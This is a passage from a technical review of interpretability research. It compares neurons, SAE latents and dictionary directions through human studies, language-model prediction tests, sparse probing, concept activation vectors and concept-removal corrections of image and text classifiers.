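The choice of units also affected which network seemed easier to understand. With directions, participants did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but with neurons there was no significant difference. To explain this, the researchers measured how closely each direction d lies along a single neuron, using

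(√p − |d|₁/|d|₂) / (√p − 1),

where p is the number of neurons, |d|₁ is the sum of the direction's absolute entries and |d|₂ is its length. With four neurons, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50's directions are spread over more neurons.

Colin and colleagues took this as a sign of greater superposition in ResNet50. But directions can be spread over several neurons without superposition, as in the example of stripes and wheels. The abstract of the journal version makes the weaker claim that ResNet50's representations are "potentially more superposed".

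### Solving the task by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, measured how accurately participants can do the task by elimination alone. The researchers repeated the task with neurons but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the neuron's activation range. These images give almost no information about what the neuron responds to, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

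The new baselines reverse the ranking of the two models. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found 83% accuracy for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer is about 26 points above its own.

But elimination probably doesn't explain why participants did better with dictionary directions than with neurons. Suppose participants recognise the pattern in a share p of trials and are right in a share b of the rest, so that their accuracy is p + (1 − p)b. If b is 0.6, the 78.8% accuracy for neurons in the first experiment implies that participants recognised the pattern 47% of the time. If they recognised it equally often for directions, b would have to be about 0.69 to produce the 83.5% accuracy there. Matching the categories should also have made elimination harder, yet the gap grew. However, Colin and colleagues looked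 through the trials and found that the matching had only partly solved the problem.

### Scores that stand in for readers

Studies with people are slow, so several groups have designed scores that imitate people's judgements and then tested the scores on people. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the *monosemanticity score*, the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit:

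MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ.

The sums run over all pairs of different images. Here aₙ is the unit's activation for image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the activations that images n and m produce in another network, usually DINOv2. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but the reported scores of up to 1.00 only make sense as a weighted average. Suppose two pictures of parrots have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to a picture of a phone. If a unit has an activation of 1 for all three pictures, its score is 0.27. If its activation for the phone is only 0.1, its score is 0.67.

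In the user study, 71 workers on Mechanical Turk compared 1,000 pairs of units. Each unit appeared as a grid of the 16 images that activated it most, and the workers chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three workers judged each pair, and the majority chose the unit with the higher score in 79.0% of pairs.

Agreement rose with the gap between the two scores, from about 56% for gaps below 0.1 to 66% for gaps of 0.1 to 0.2 and over 90% for gaps above 0.5. The experiment used similar numbers of pairs with small and large gaps by design, but large gaps are unusual in practice. For one of the SAEs, the average latent scored 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so two random latents would typically differ by about 0.2. The score is therefore good at separating very clear units from very unclear ones, but its ranking of two ordinary latents often differs from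 people's.

The score is also a questionable way to compare latents with neurons. In the last layer of the CLIP network that Pach and colleagues studied, the neurons had an average score of 0.0135, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. The scores are probably this similar because most images activate each neuron to some degree. It is less likely that hundreds of neurons are all equally unclear. After rescaling, an image in the middle of a neuron's range has a weight of about 0.5, so the score is close to the average similarity of all image pairs, whatever the neuron's top images show. Sparse latents avoid this because most images get a weight of zero.

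In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) score a unit using only its top examples, cropped to the part that matters for the unit. Their *clarity* score is the average similarity between the crops' activation vectors in a network such as CLIP. For *polysemanticity*, they divide the crops into two clusters, add up the activation vectors in each cluster, and subtract the cosine between the two sums from one. This score is close to 0 if a neuron's crops show only apples, because the two clusters are then nearly the same, and higher if one cluster shows apples and the other shows sports.

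More than 218 Mechanical Turk workers took part in separate studies of clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity between units. The computed scores correlated with the workers' judgements at above 0.74. Dreyer and colleagues also tried measuring polysemanticity by how much clearer the examples become when split into clusters, but this measure agreed less well with people's judgements.

In another task, participants saw three concepts and picked the one that didn't belong. The computed scores often did better than the participants. The scores may be more reliable than people, but Dreyer and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk workers have a reason to hurry. Pach and colleagues paid two cents per answer, so the same concern applies to their study.

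### Pointing at a concept and describing it

A harder test is to show people a unit's examples and ask where it will respond in a new image. In the main part of *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a latent, heatmaps of where it responds in each, and a synthetic image made to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the latent to respond in a new image. Others described the latent in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

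The researchers trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of each of six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The two ViT networks learned from labelled images. The other four are *foundation models*, trained on large image collections for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

The pointing score compares the latent's activation at the clicked pixel with the rest of the heatmap. A click where the activation equals the image's average scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest pixel scores 1. In between, the score depends on the share of pixels with lower activation. For example, if the average activation is higher than that of 70% of pixels, a click on a pixel with higher activation than 85% of pixels scores 0.75, because 85% is halfway between 70% and 100%.

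| Network | Median pointing score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence | Variance the SAE preserved | Latents found again with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 72% | 80% |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 71% | 65% |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 73% | 50% |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 82% | 51% |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 90% | 77% |
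| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 80% | 84% |

All four foundation models were harder to read than ViT-B, the network of similar size trained on labelled images. The study did not test neurons for comparison, so its results don't establish whether the SAEs helped. The same kind of SAE produced more readable latents in some networks than in others. The technical quality of the SAE did not predict how well people would do. SigLIP's SAE preserved the most variance and DINOv2's latents were the most stable, yet these two networks had the lowest pointing scores.

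Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it was the model on which they pointed least accurately and agreed least about what the latents meant. People's confidence that they understand a unit is therefore a poor measure of whether they actually understand it.

The locality of the latents' activations did predict readability. The researchers measured locality with the same formula they had used for directions and neurons, but applied it to the pixels of a heatmap. Across the six networks, locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with pointing. The scoring method doesn't explain this correlation, because it puts local latents at a slight disadvantage. A random click scores 0.75 − 0.5q on average, where q is the share of pixels with below-average activation, and q tends to be high for local latents. Networks whose activations reflected people's broad judgements of similarity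 between kinds of object were also easier to read.

In Colin and colleagues' study of six networks, all three readability measures correlated negatively with ImageNet accuracy and image segmentation performance (−0.48 to −0.77), but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability, but six networks are too few for such a firm conclusion. The results give no sign that more capable networks are easier to read, and they leave open whether such networks are harder to read.

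### Comparing sets of concepts

Readers can also judge whole sets of discovered concepts. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) compared their method with ACE and MCD on a ResNet50. ConEx first asks a language model for visual attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak", then uses a segmentation model to find them in images. Each concept's direction is the Pattern-CAV between segments that show that concept and segments that show other concepts.

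In the study, 58 participants did the same five-way matching task that Zhang, Madumal and colleagues had used to compare PCA, clustering and NMF. Participants also described the concepts, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were.

| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | Similarity of descriptions of different concepts |
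|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

More of MCD's concepts than ACE's were recognisable, but participants matched MCD's correctly far less often. One likely reason is that people described different MCD concepts in similar terms, so several of the five choices may have seemed to fit.

All three methods used the same network, so ConEx's advantage can't come from clearer neurons. ConEx begins with named attributes, which should make its concepts easy to recognise. Elisha and colleagues didn't ask participants to predict the classifier's output, so the study doesn't show whether recognising the concepts helps people understand its decisions.

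### Predicting a classifier's output

Poché and colleagues tested prediction using language models in place of human readers. The networks being explained were text classifiers built from DistilBERT, T5 and Llama-3-8B. They sorted short biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment, or tweets by emotion.

The test has three phases. In the initial phase, the reader gets a description of the task and may also get a global explanation, which lists the important concepts and how much each one matters for each class. In the learning phase, the reader sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with an explanation of each. In the evaluation phase, the reader predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts without explanations of them, because an explanation could give away the answer. Some versions leave out the learning phase.

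The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. Since the classifier was wrong on half of the selected texts, a reader that ignored the explanation and always gave the correct label would score about 50%.

The reader sees each concept as either a short list of words that activate it strongly or a label chosen from a list that another language model wrote. It sees only concepts with more than 5% of the total importance for at least one class. With 500 concepts, the average share is 0.2%, so this threshold is 25 times the average.

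Poché and colleagues compared NMF, a sparse autoencoder, PCA, SVD and *independent component analysis* (ICA), which finds directions whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible. They also tested explanations that used the raw neurons and a condition with no explanation. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, method, prompt and other choices, and cost about $7 with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. Because some combinations are harder than others, they treated each as a vote. One method beats another if it has the higher score in at least half of their comparisons, with ties counting as half.

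With real class names, explanations made no clear difference. GPT-4o-mini could recognise a surgeon's biography without help and apparently ignored the concepts. The researchers repeated the test with anonymous classes, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". This time the explanations clearly helped, but part of the gain may come from readers working out what the classes are. If the words "teeth" and "clinic" are important for Class_4, a reader can guess that Class_4 means dentists and then classify the biographies without learning anything about the classifier's peculiarities. This matters most in the version without a learning phase, where a reader with no explanation can only guess which class is which.

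The table gives the ranks for all combinations and for each dataset and classifier. NMF could run only on the versions of DistilBERT and T5 that the researchers had fine-tuned for it, with a ReLU before the explained layer.

| Settings | NMF | SAE | ICA | Raw neurons | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Biographies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
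| IMDB reviews | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Tweets | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| DistilBERT | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT with ReLU | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| T5 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| T5 with ReLU | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

NMF ranked first overall, and the SAE and ICA tied for second. But raw neurons beat the SAE on two of the four datasets and on both classifiers with a ReLU. The SAE ranked above the neurons when the reader saw the concepts as word lists, but the SAE, the neurons and NMF tied for first when the reader saw labels.

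Poché and colleagues repeated part of the test with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. NMF again ranked first with both models. The SAE ranked above the neurons with Flash but below them with Pro. Not all of the differences between NMF, neurons and the SAE were significant.

All three readers date from 2024 and are much weaker than current language models. A stronger reader might benefit more from the same explanations or need them less, so the ranking could change. The SAE was an early design with an L1 penalty, and Poché and colleagues think their results probably underestimate SAEs. They also warn that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking.

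### Does clarity help readers predict?

The difference between ICA and PCA is the best evidence that the way a method divides information into concepts matters. The version of ICA that Poché and colleagues used starts from PCA's leading directions and recombines them, so with the same number of concepts, the two methods preserve exactly the same information and differ only in how they divide it. Yet ICA tied for second place, while PCA did worse than no explanation at all. PCA's directions often mix concepts, as the example of cats and cars showed, and this seems to have misled the reader. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers chose the number of concepts separately for each method and dataset.

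The results comparing neurons with dictionaries are less consistent. NMF did well both with people who looked at images and with language models that predicted the outputs of text classifiers, but no study gave readers the same units for both tasks. The SAE had no reliable advantage over the neurons in prediction.

The extra ReLU may have made the neurons themselves clearer in some of the classifiers. In DistilBERT, they ranked fourth out of six without it and first out of seven with it. In T5, they rose from fourth to second. This fits the expectation that a ReLU makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons, although Poché and colleagues didn't measure the neurons' clarity. If the neurons did become clearer, these results also favour clear units, and a dictionary isn't always needed to get them.

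A method can rank high in this test even if its concepts don't look clear to a person. In one of the prompts, an NMF concept appears as "faith", "elizabeth", "henry", "kelly" and "london". Few people would see a concept in those words that helps tell professors from photographers. Poché and colleagues found that readers did better with methods that preserved the classifier's activations and outputs more exactly and gave simpler explanations. They suspect the descriptions of the concepts are now the main obstacle.

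The tests with people also leave out much of what prediction requires, such as knowing about weak activations, inputs the unit misses, and how the network combines its units. For NMF on two image classifiers, at least, people recognise patterns more easily in dictionary directions than in neurons. None of these studies asked people to predict a network's outputs from both kinds of unit, so whether this advantage would improve their predictions remains untested.

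## Probing experiments on neurons, directions and sparse latents

The accuracy of a sparse probe can indicate how semantically clear a network's units are, without a person having to interpret them. A sparse probe uses only a few units, so it predicts a concept more accurately when that concept has its own unit. A ridge probe can draw on all the units, so it doesn't have the same advantage.

### How few neurons are enough

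In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes that could use at most k neurons and measured how well the probes worked as k fell to 1. They tested over 100 concepts, such as a text's language or a word's part of speech, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

A layer has too many neurons to try every set of k neurons, so the researchers first kept only those whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. For small k, they then used an algorithm that can prove which set is best. For larger k, they retrained the probe repeatedly and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights each time.

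In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to Python code and little else, so one neuron was enough to detect it. Gurnee and colleagues caution that no current method can prove that a neuron is monosemantic. Probing results also depend on the choice of examples. If the examples for a politician probe include only the names of politicians and of other people, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general.

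In the early layers, a combination of polysemantic neurons represents the phrase "social security", and each of them also responds to many unrelated phrases. Suppose 1 in 10,000 phrases is "social security", and each of three neurons activates for it and for a random 1% of all other phrases. When one neuron is active, the probability that the phrase is "social security" is only about 1%. It rises to 50% when two particular neurons are active and to 99% when all three are. A probe therefore needs several neurons, but far fewer than the whole layer.

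Larger models used fewer neurons per concept on average. Some concepts gained a neuron of their own as models grew, while others split into narrower concepts or hardly changed.

### SAE latents on 113 detection tasks

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gave "social security" its own latent, a probe for it would have only one weight to learn, so it should need fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page.

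The experiments used the activations of one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe was a logistic classifier with an L1 penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. The probes on the original activations used five ordinary methods, including ridge-penalised logistic regression and a small neural network. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

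With so many probes, a probe could easily score best on the test data by luck. The researchers therefore chose the best probe for each task on separate validation data and only then measured its test score. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with the SAE probes added.

In the experiments with label noise and shifted data, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the study instead compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression.

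| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 examples, balanced classes | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in the average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain at any level |
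| Shifted data | Translated or otherwise altered test texts, 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

When Kantamneni and colleagues compared the best SAE probe directly with the best ordinary one, the ordinary one still did better on average. The result therefore isn't explained by having more probes to choose from, which raises the chance of picking one that did well on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues also found no overall gain on Llama-3.1-8B, where they repeated every condition except shifted data.

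One likely reason is lost information. *Position* points out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information about a token than the original activations do. The benchmark results fit this explanation, because SAEs with more active latents produced better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. But lost information is a weaker explanation when data are scarce. With ten examples, a probe can't make good use of all the information in thousands of neurons, so a probe on a few clear latents could still have done better.

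The latents also matched the concepts imperfectly. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. It didn't activate at all on the French phrase. This latent meets the first half of semantic clarity, since the inputs that activate it are alike. But if the concept includes living rooms in any language, it fails the second half because it misses the French examples.

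The researchers also asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to this task, then removed the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the French score by 0.024, a small part of the drop caused by translation. The latent ranked last, described as detecting laboratory equipment, had the highest French score of the eight (0.65).

In one case a single latent did better than a logistic regression probe. The latent seemed to detect ungrammatical text, but its output often differed from the labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. The researchers had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's for 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority label more often than logistic regression did, probably because a single latent can't fit the peculiarities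 of wrong labels.

However, the vote isn't a reliable standard. It rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but grammatical English. The latent and the three models may all tend to classify unusual word order as ungrammatical.

Clear units had a larger advantage when the probe used a whole text. A common method takes each unit's highest activation across all tokens. The choice of units affects this method because a mixed neuron's maximum may come from an irrelevant concept. SAE probes that used these maxima beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 tasks, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token.

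The researchers then improved the ordinary probes by letting them learn how much weight to give each token. The SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%, which showed that much of its apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, but they tested one dataset and also used each neuron's maximum across tokens for the ordinary probe.

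Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. They warn that even a network's true concepts might give probes only a mild advantage, and suggest testing this on models trained on board games, where researchers know what the concepts should be.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

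*Position* argues that these experiments test SAEs on the wrong task. Someone who trains a probe for basketball players already knows the concept, and there are many good ways to detect a known concept. The same applies to an evaluation by Wu and colleagues with 500 named concepts, in which logistic regression and asking a language model both beat an SAE. According to the paper, SAEs are most useful when researchers are looking for a concept they don't already know, such as what makes people click on a headline.

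Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activation vectors of texts, selected latents that predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe each one. They used the descriptions as hypotheses about the outcome. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, direct prompting, or the same procedure without the SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

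In the other main example, Lindsey and colleagues used a method closely related to SAEs. After a language model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the next line began. Changing the model's activations confirmed that it was planning the rhyme.

Latents can be useful for discovery even if they miss many examples. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, researchers can label whether each headline is about a protest and test the idea without the latent, so it doesn't matter much if the latent misses half the protest headlines. But the headlines it responds to must have something in common for researchers to be able to name the concept.

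The best support for this argument is Movva and colleagues' comparison of their procedure with and without the SAE, because both versions start from the same information. Repeating the comparison with the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues used would show how much of the advantage depends on what the SAE learned. The rhyming example shows that latents can lead to a finding that researchers can verify, but it doesn't show that other methods would have missed it.

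Kantamneni and colleagues also found a shortcut in the benchmark that nobody had named beforehand. One latent distinguished human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, although it mainly responded to punctuation. They then noticed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But when they later ran their logistic probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too was most active on punctuation.

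An ordinary probe can reveal an unknown concept if there is a labelled outcome to predict. But it gives only one direction, which may combine several shortcuts, while an SAE can separate them into different latents.

Testing a hypothesis against new labels can't recover another hypothesis that the SAE or its description left out. In the benchmark, one latent identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher who tested that description would correctly reject it but would not learn that the latent identified Italian places.

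*Position* also acknowledges promising results for known concepts, so the distinction is about where SAEs have the greatest advantage. An auditor of the skin-lesion classifier could use an SAE to notice the coloured patches and then train an ordinary probe to find all of them.

### The same CAV in two bases

A speaking test should measure how well someone speaks English, whatever their gender or first language. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) examines two neural networks that grade such tests. One, based on BERT, reads a transcript, and the other, based on Whisper, also receives the audio. For 1,657 speakers in the training data, the researchers had the human score and information such as age, gender and first language.

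For each concept, the researchers used a linear classifier with a ridge penalty to fit two concept activation vectors (CAVs), one to a layer's activations and one to the latents of a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on that layer. The second CAV has one weight per latent. Multiplying it by the SAE's decoder matrix turns it into a direction in the original activation space, so they could measure both CAVs in the same way.

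Their measure of influence is one minus the cosine between the CAV and the gradient of the predicted score, averaged over speakers. A value of 1 means that a small step along the CAV doesn't change the score. The step raises the score if the value is below 1 and lowers it if the value is above 1. The table compares the last hidden layer of the BERT grader, which has 20 neurons, with the 2,048-dimensional input to the Whisper grader's final layers. "A2 or above" and "B2 or above" are levels of English, which ought to affect the score.

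| Concept | BERT, activations | BERT, SAE | Whisper, activations | Whisper, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 or above | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| B2 or above | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Female | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| First language Dutch | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| First language Gujarati | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Concepts were easier to detect from the latents. On the original activations, classifiers for more than half of the first languages had failed in three of the four layers, giving nearly every speaker the same label, while none failed on the latents. But the measured influence usually moved towards 1, most of all for Dutch in the BERT grader. Labroo and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't improve the measurement of bias, because they weaken the signal needed for an audit.

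The original values may not be correct. Dutch speakers scored on average 0.82 points higher than the others on a scale from 0 to 6, so a CAV for Dutch probably also captures some proficiency. A cleaner Dutch direction would then influence the score less, as the SAE's did. But the influence of A2 proficiency also fell, which suggests that the SAE lost something useful. Testing a grader with a deliberately inserted bias of known size would help distinguish these explanations.

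The choice of classifier is also part of the problem. Suppose the researchers had used Pattern-CAVs. The difference between the average latent activations, mapped back through the decoder, is

W_dec(mean f with concept − mean f without) = mean x̂ with concept − mean x̂ without.

If the SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly, this equals the Pattern-CAV of the original activations, no matter how clear or mixed the latents are. A change of basis can therefore affect a Pattern-CAV only through reconstruction error. A classifier's CAV can also change because its weights adapt to the new units. In the earlier example with overlapping directions, a classifier trained on the activations gave u − 0.5v, while one trained on clean latents and mapped back would give the correct direction, u. The study doesn't separate this effect from reconstruction error.

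Better detection from the latents doesn't show that they were clear either. The SAE for the BERT layer in the table turned 20 neurons into 80 latents, with up to 16 active at a time, and a linear classifier can separate examples more easily when it has more units. Comparison with a random dictionary of the same size would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra units. The accuracies reported for the original activations were also measured on the training data.

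At the Whisper layer, a classifier for gender was 85% accurate, but the measure of influence was 1.02, so gender hardly affected the score.

### How much depends on the random examples

A CAV is unreliable partly because analysts usually choose the examples without the concept at random. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) kept the examples with the concept fixed and varied the number N of random ones. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a logistic classifier's CAV falls in proportion to 1/N. Experiments on images, text, tables and combined image-text models confirmed this for several kinds of CAV.

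TCAV scores often stayed unstable because they use only the sign of each directional derivative. If the true derivative for an input is zero, even a tiny error in the CAV makes the estimated derivative positive or negative, so the input's contribution can change between 1 and 0. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging TCAV scores over several runs with moderately large random sets. For correcting a network, where the direction itself matters, they recommend one large random set and the difference between means, which also required the least computation.

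Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use all the examples for a single CAV and change the score instead. Their α-TCAV replaces each input's 0 or 1 with

Φ(S/τ),

where S is the directional derivative, τ is its standard deviation across random samples, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A derivative one standard deviation above zero contributes 0.84 instead of 1, and one only a tenth of a standard deviation above zero contributes 0.54.

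In their mathematical model, this is the probability that the true derivative is positive. If the true derivative is zero, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for TCAV. Adding examples doesn't reduce this variance, because τ shrinks with S. A gentler version matches the average of several TCAV runs with about a third less variance.

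### Sampling, correlation and mixed units

More examples can also bring a CAV closer to the wrong direction. Schnoor and colleagues fitted CAVs for ten bird attributes, using 40, 160 or 400 images. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV can include other features of those species. The researchers therefore built a second reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences.

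With more images, the scores varied less between samples. But for some versions of α-TCAV, the error relative to the species-balanced reference rose slightly as the CAVs converged on a direction that partly represented species.

In the X-ray example, the correct direction for the marker is u, but the Pattern-CAV is u + 0.6v because pneumonia is more common in images with the marker. This correlation adds a squared error of 0.6², or 0.36. Suppose the images also vary along 1,000 other directions, with a variance of 0.01 in each. Sampling then adds an expected squared error of about 0.41 with 50 images in each group and 0.004 with 5,000, while the error from the correlation stays at 0.36.

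If only the random group grows, about half of the sampling error remains, because the 50 images with the marker stay the same. This is common, since concepts in the Broden collection have about 50 examples on average. A CAV can then look stable from run to run and still reflect the peculiarities of those 50 images.

Mixed neurons don't contribute to any of these figures. Clean latents could remove the tilt that overlapping directions cause in a classifier's CAV, but a Pattern-CAV doesn't have this tilt. No experiment has yet measured all three sources of error on the same network. The bird experiment separates the effect of sampling from that of correlation, and the speaking-test experiment changes the units but doesn't control the correlations.

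Ridge-penalised probes favour directions along which activations vary a lot, which can lead them to rely on shortcuts, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. If a shortcut changes the activations five times as much as the real evidence does, a probe needs only a fifth of the weight to use it, and the penalty on that weight is 1/25 as large. Whitening the activations before training evens out the variance and so removes this bias.

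In the X-ray example, it also removes the mixing that the penalty caused. In whitened coordinates, the penalty on the weights w becomes λwᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the original activations. The best weights are then

w = Σ⁻¹cov(a, c)/(1 + λ).

A stronger penalty shortens w but doesn't change its direction. Without noise, the probe therefore finds the marker's direction u at every penalty strength, instead of moving towards u + 0.6v. But whitening doesn't remove the mixing caused by noise or the tilt caused by overlapping directions.

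Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on probes that predict a label when a shortcut is available. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird, whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the group of images where the probe was least accurate. It also helped on CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is a negation word such as "not", perhaps because negation words aren't a high-variance feature or are themselves useful evidence.

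These gains didn't require clearer units, because whitening followed by a ridge probe gives the same predictions however the neurons are rotated. Scaling each neuron separately does depend on the neurons' axes, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 23.6 points lower than with whitening.

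## Model correction and steering experiments

A correction can fail because the network keeps using the unwanted feature or because it loses something it needs. Experiments therefore need at least two test sets, one in which the feature points to the wrong answer and one without the feature. For example, if a skin classifier has learned to associate coloured patches with benign lesions, the first set would contain cancers beside patches. A classifier that calls every lesion malignant would get all of these right, so the first set alone is not enough.

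### Removing an orthogonalised direction

Erogullari and colleagues measured both effects on a VGG16 classifier for blond hair. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the training photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that the classifier would treat timestamps as evidence of blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without one, so that the timestamp's CAV could pick up the box as well.

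The researchers first fitted a separate Pattern-CAV for the timestamp, the box and each of 40 facial attributes. They then adjusted all the CAVs together by minimising

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where L_CAV is the Pattern-CAV's own fitting error, the rows of C are the CAVs and I is the identity matrix. The second term grows when two CAVs overlap. In this experiment, overlap between selected pairs counted more heavily.

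P-ClArC then removed the timestamp direction given by either the original or the adjusted CAV. The uncorrected classifier did poorly when every test image had a timestamp. Removing the original direction helped slightly on those images but considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. Removing the adjusted direction let the classifier do well on both sets.

The original CAV probably did so much damage because it also encoded hair colour, which the classifier needs. Photographs of blond people were 80 times as likely to have a timestamp, so the average difference between images with and without a timestamp must include a large hair-colour component. Blond hair was one of the 40 attributes, so the adjustment pushed the timestamp's CAV away from it. Fitting the CAV to images of one class, as Delzer and Bender advise, would have been a harder baseline to beat, because it would also have kept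 out hair colour, though not the white box.

Both corrections removed one direction from the same layer of the same network. The neurons were therefore identical, so the comparison tests the clarity of the direction rather than that of the neurons.

Making the 40 attribute CAVs nearly orthogonal only slightly reduced how well they detected their attributes on average. Detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". Average detection dropped sharply when α was very large, because the penalty then produced directions that were orthogonal but no longer matched their concepts.

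The adjusted CAVs also helped with *steering*, changing a network's activations to produce a chosen change in its output. Erogullari and colleagues added the "necktie" direction to the activations of an image generator. The original CAV added a moustache and glasses along with the necktie, while the adjusted CAV mostly added only the necktie. They judged this by looking at examples and did not measure how often it happened.

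Holstege and colleagues tested collateral damage in another way, using their method for fitting orthogonal directions for the unwanted concept and the task. They trained a text classifier to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without "!!" at the end. The classifier had no reason to rely on exclamation marks, so removing that concept from its activations should have made no difference. They then estimated the directions to remove from data in which "!!" was correlated with the correct answer. Four existing removal methods lowered the classifier's accuracy, more so as the correlation grew stronger, while the orthogonal method did not.

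One reason is its stopping rule, which lets it remove a direction only if that direction predicts the unwanted concept better than it predicts the task. Methods without such a rule can go on to remove the task's own direction.

The method also had higher worst-group accuracy than the other four on two image datasets with shortcuts, Waterbirds and CelebA, especially when the correlation was strong. On text, it only matched the best of the other methods. Holstege and colleagues suspect that training had made the two concepts overlap in the text model. They trained a new final classifier after each removal, so these results measure how much useful information remained, not how the original classifier would have behaved.

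### Correcting only some inputs

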